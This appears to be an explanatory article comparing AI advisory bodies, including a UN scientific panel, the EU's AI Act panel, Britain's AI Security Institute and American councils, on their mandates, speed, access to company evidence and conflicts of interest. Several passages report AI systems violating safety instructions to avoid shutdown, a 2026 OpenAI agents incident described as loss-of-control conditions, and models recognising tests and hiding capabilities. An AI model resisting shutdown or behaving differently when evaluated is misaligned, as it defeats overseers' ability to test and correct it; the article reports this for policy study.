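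American advisory bodies have usually had more freedom to recommend policy than the international ones. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to study AI in both defence and the economy. In its final report in 2021, the commission proposed that the government raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and then it closed. A law passed at the start of 2021 required a National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president on subjects including competitiveness and the workforce.

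President Donald Trump revived the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology by executive order in January 2025, with AI among its main subjects. The first members he named, in March 2026, were mostly technology executives and investors, including the heads of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and Meta. They know the industry from working in it, but such a council is poorly placed to question companies that its members run.

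| Body | Who sets its tasks | Main exclusions | Can it act unasked? | What it may recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The General Assembly requires a yearly report; members choose the subjects of briefs | Military AI | Yes, through briefs | No policies; it may describe options |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments agreed the general subject; the authors choose the contents | AI built for a single task | Yes, through updates | No policies; it may describe options |
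| EU scientific panel | The AI Act and requests from the Commission | Military, defence and national security uses | Yes, through alerts | Advice on particular models and on enforcement |
| AI Security Institute | British ministers | No focus on bias or freedom of speech since 2025 | Within ministers' priorities | Technical advice to government and companies |

### A yearly report on a fast-moving technology

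Even a yearly report can lag behind AI, though it is quick by the standards of international science. Oweke notes that the climate panel takes six to seven years over each cycle. The preliminary report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The report's chart of test scores ends in May 2026, so its evidence would be fourteen months old if the next report appeared in July 2027. At the slower rate, AI systems would by then be completing such tasks four times as long as in May 2026, and at the faster rate about eleven times as long.

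The summer of 2026 gave an early example. In the report of 1 July, the panel's members wrote that AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. The OpenAI agents were active between May and July. By 21 September, Bengio could say that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's brief updated the report in less than twelve weeks, whereas the next annual report would have taken about a year.

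The panel can produce thematic briefs faster than its annual reports, but Oweke points out that the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny. The panel issued its first brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for a meeting of world leaders. A mistake in a hurried brief could do lasting damage, as ALPAC's report did when readers took its judgement about the mid-1960s for a permanent one. The panel posts corrected versions at the same address and keeps the earlier ones available, so readers can at least see what has changed.

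Some findings, such as test scores, can be out of date within weeks, while others hold for longer. For example, the members reported that AI systems work much worse in most of the world's languages than in English, and that recent studies show no narrowing of the gap. An annual report suits lasting problems like this one, but new capabilities and incidents are better covered in short updates.

Whatever the timetable, governments face what the members call the "evidence dilemma", a concept from the International AI Safety Report. They can act early on thin evidence, or wait for good evidence and risk being too late to change the outcome.

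### Evidence that companies hold

Like the climate panel, the UN panel can only assess existing research. Universities and public agencies measure the atmosphere and publish the results, but much of the evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. In 2025 private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable new models. The preliminary report notes that these companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. The members concluded that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

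The brief on the OpenAI incident relied on this goodwill. It used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. With two companies involved, one could partly check the other's account, and METR could examine both. The panel might never learn of an incident that stayed inside a single company. It has no right to demand documents, so it can only choose subjects on which there is published evidence.

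The other bodies have better access. When the EU's panel needs information from a developer for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it, and the Commission can fine a company that does not supply it. The AI Security Institute can test unreleased models, but only because companies agree, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw. Even full access might not be enough. The UN panel's members warn that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently or hide what they can do.

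Experts on AI panels often come from the industry that produces the evidence they assess. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but in June the European Union asked how the panel would manage those conflicts in practice and keep members' employers out of its private discussions. Excluding everyone with industry ties would deprive the panel of people who have worked on the largest models, since few universities can afford to train such models.

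### Whether narrow mandates were the price of agreement

The argument for accepting these limits is that governments would not otherwise have created a panel to which they all belong. Armed forces do not want outside scientists examining their weapons, and the ban on recommendations makes agreement easier, as it does in the climate panel. UN diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons and military AI in separate talks, so the exclusion did not remove the subject from the UN.

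The UN summary of the adoption meeting supports the idea of a bargain. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up their priorities, which included help in building their own expertise. The European Union said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Both sides got something in the final resolution. But the drafts do not show who asked for the military exclusion, or whether any government would have blocked the panel without it.

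Critics can reply that the limits on the panel's mandate gave up a great deal and did not achieve their purpose. The United States, home to about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters, voted against the members anyway. The exclusion also removes the uses of AI about which governments publish least, where an outside assessment might therefore add most. A panel that cannot make recommendations also disappoints the developing countries that asked for them, many of which have few experts to turn evidence into policy.

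The American vote weakens the argument for the bargain without refuting it. The panel survived that vote by 117 to 2, and it might have had far less support if its mandate had covered weapons. Two years earlier, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford had suggested dividing the work between a broad assessment under the UN and a separate, more focused scientific report on risks. Governments now have roughly that arrangement, though neither body makes recommendations or covers military AI in any depth. The General Assembly could widen the UN panel's mandate at the 2027 review, but governments that now regret the panel could use the same review to try to narrow it.
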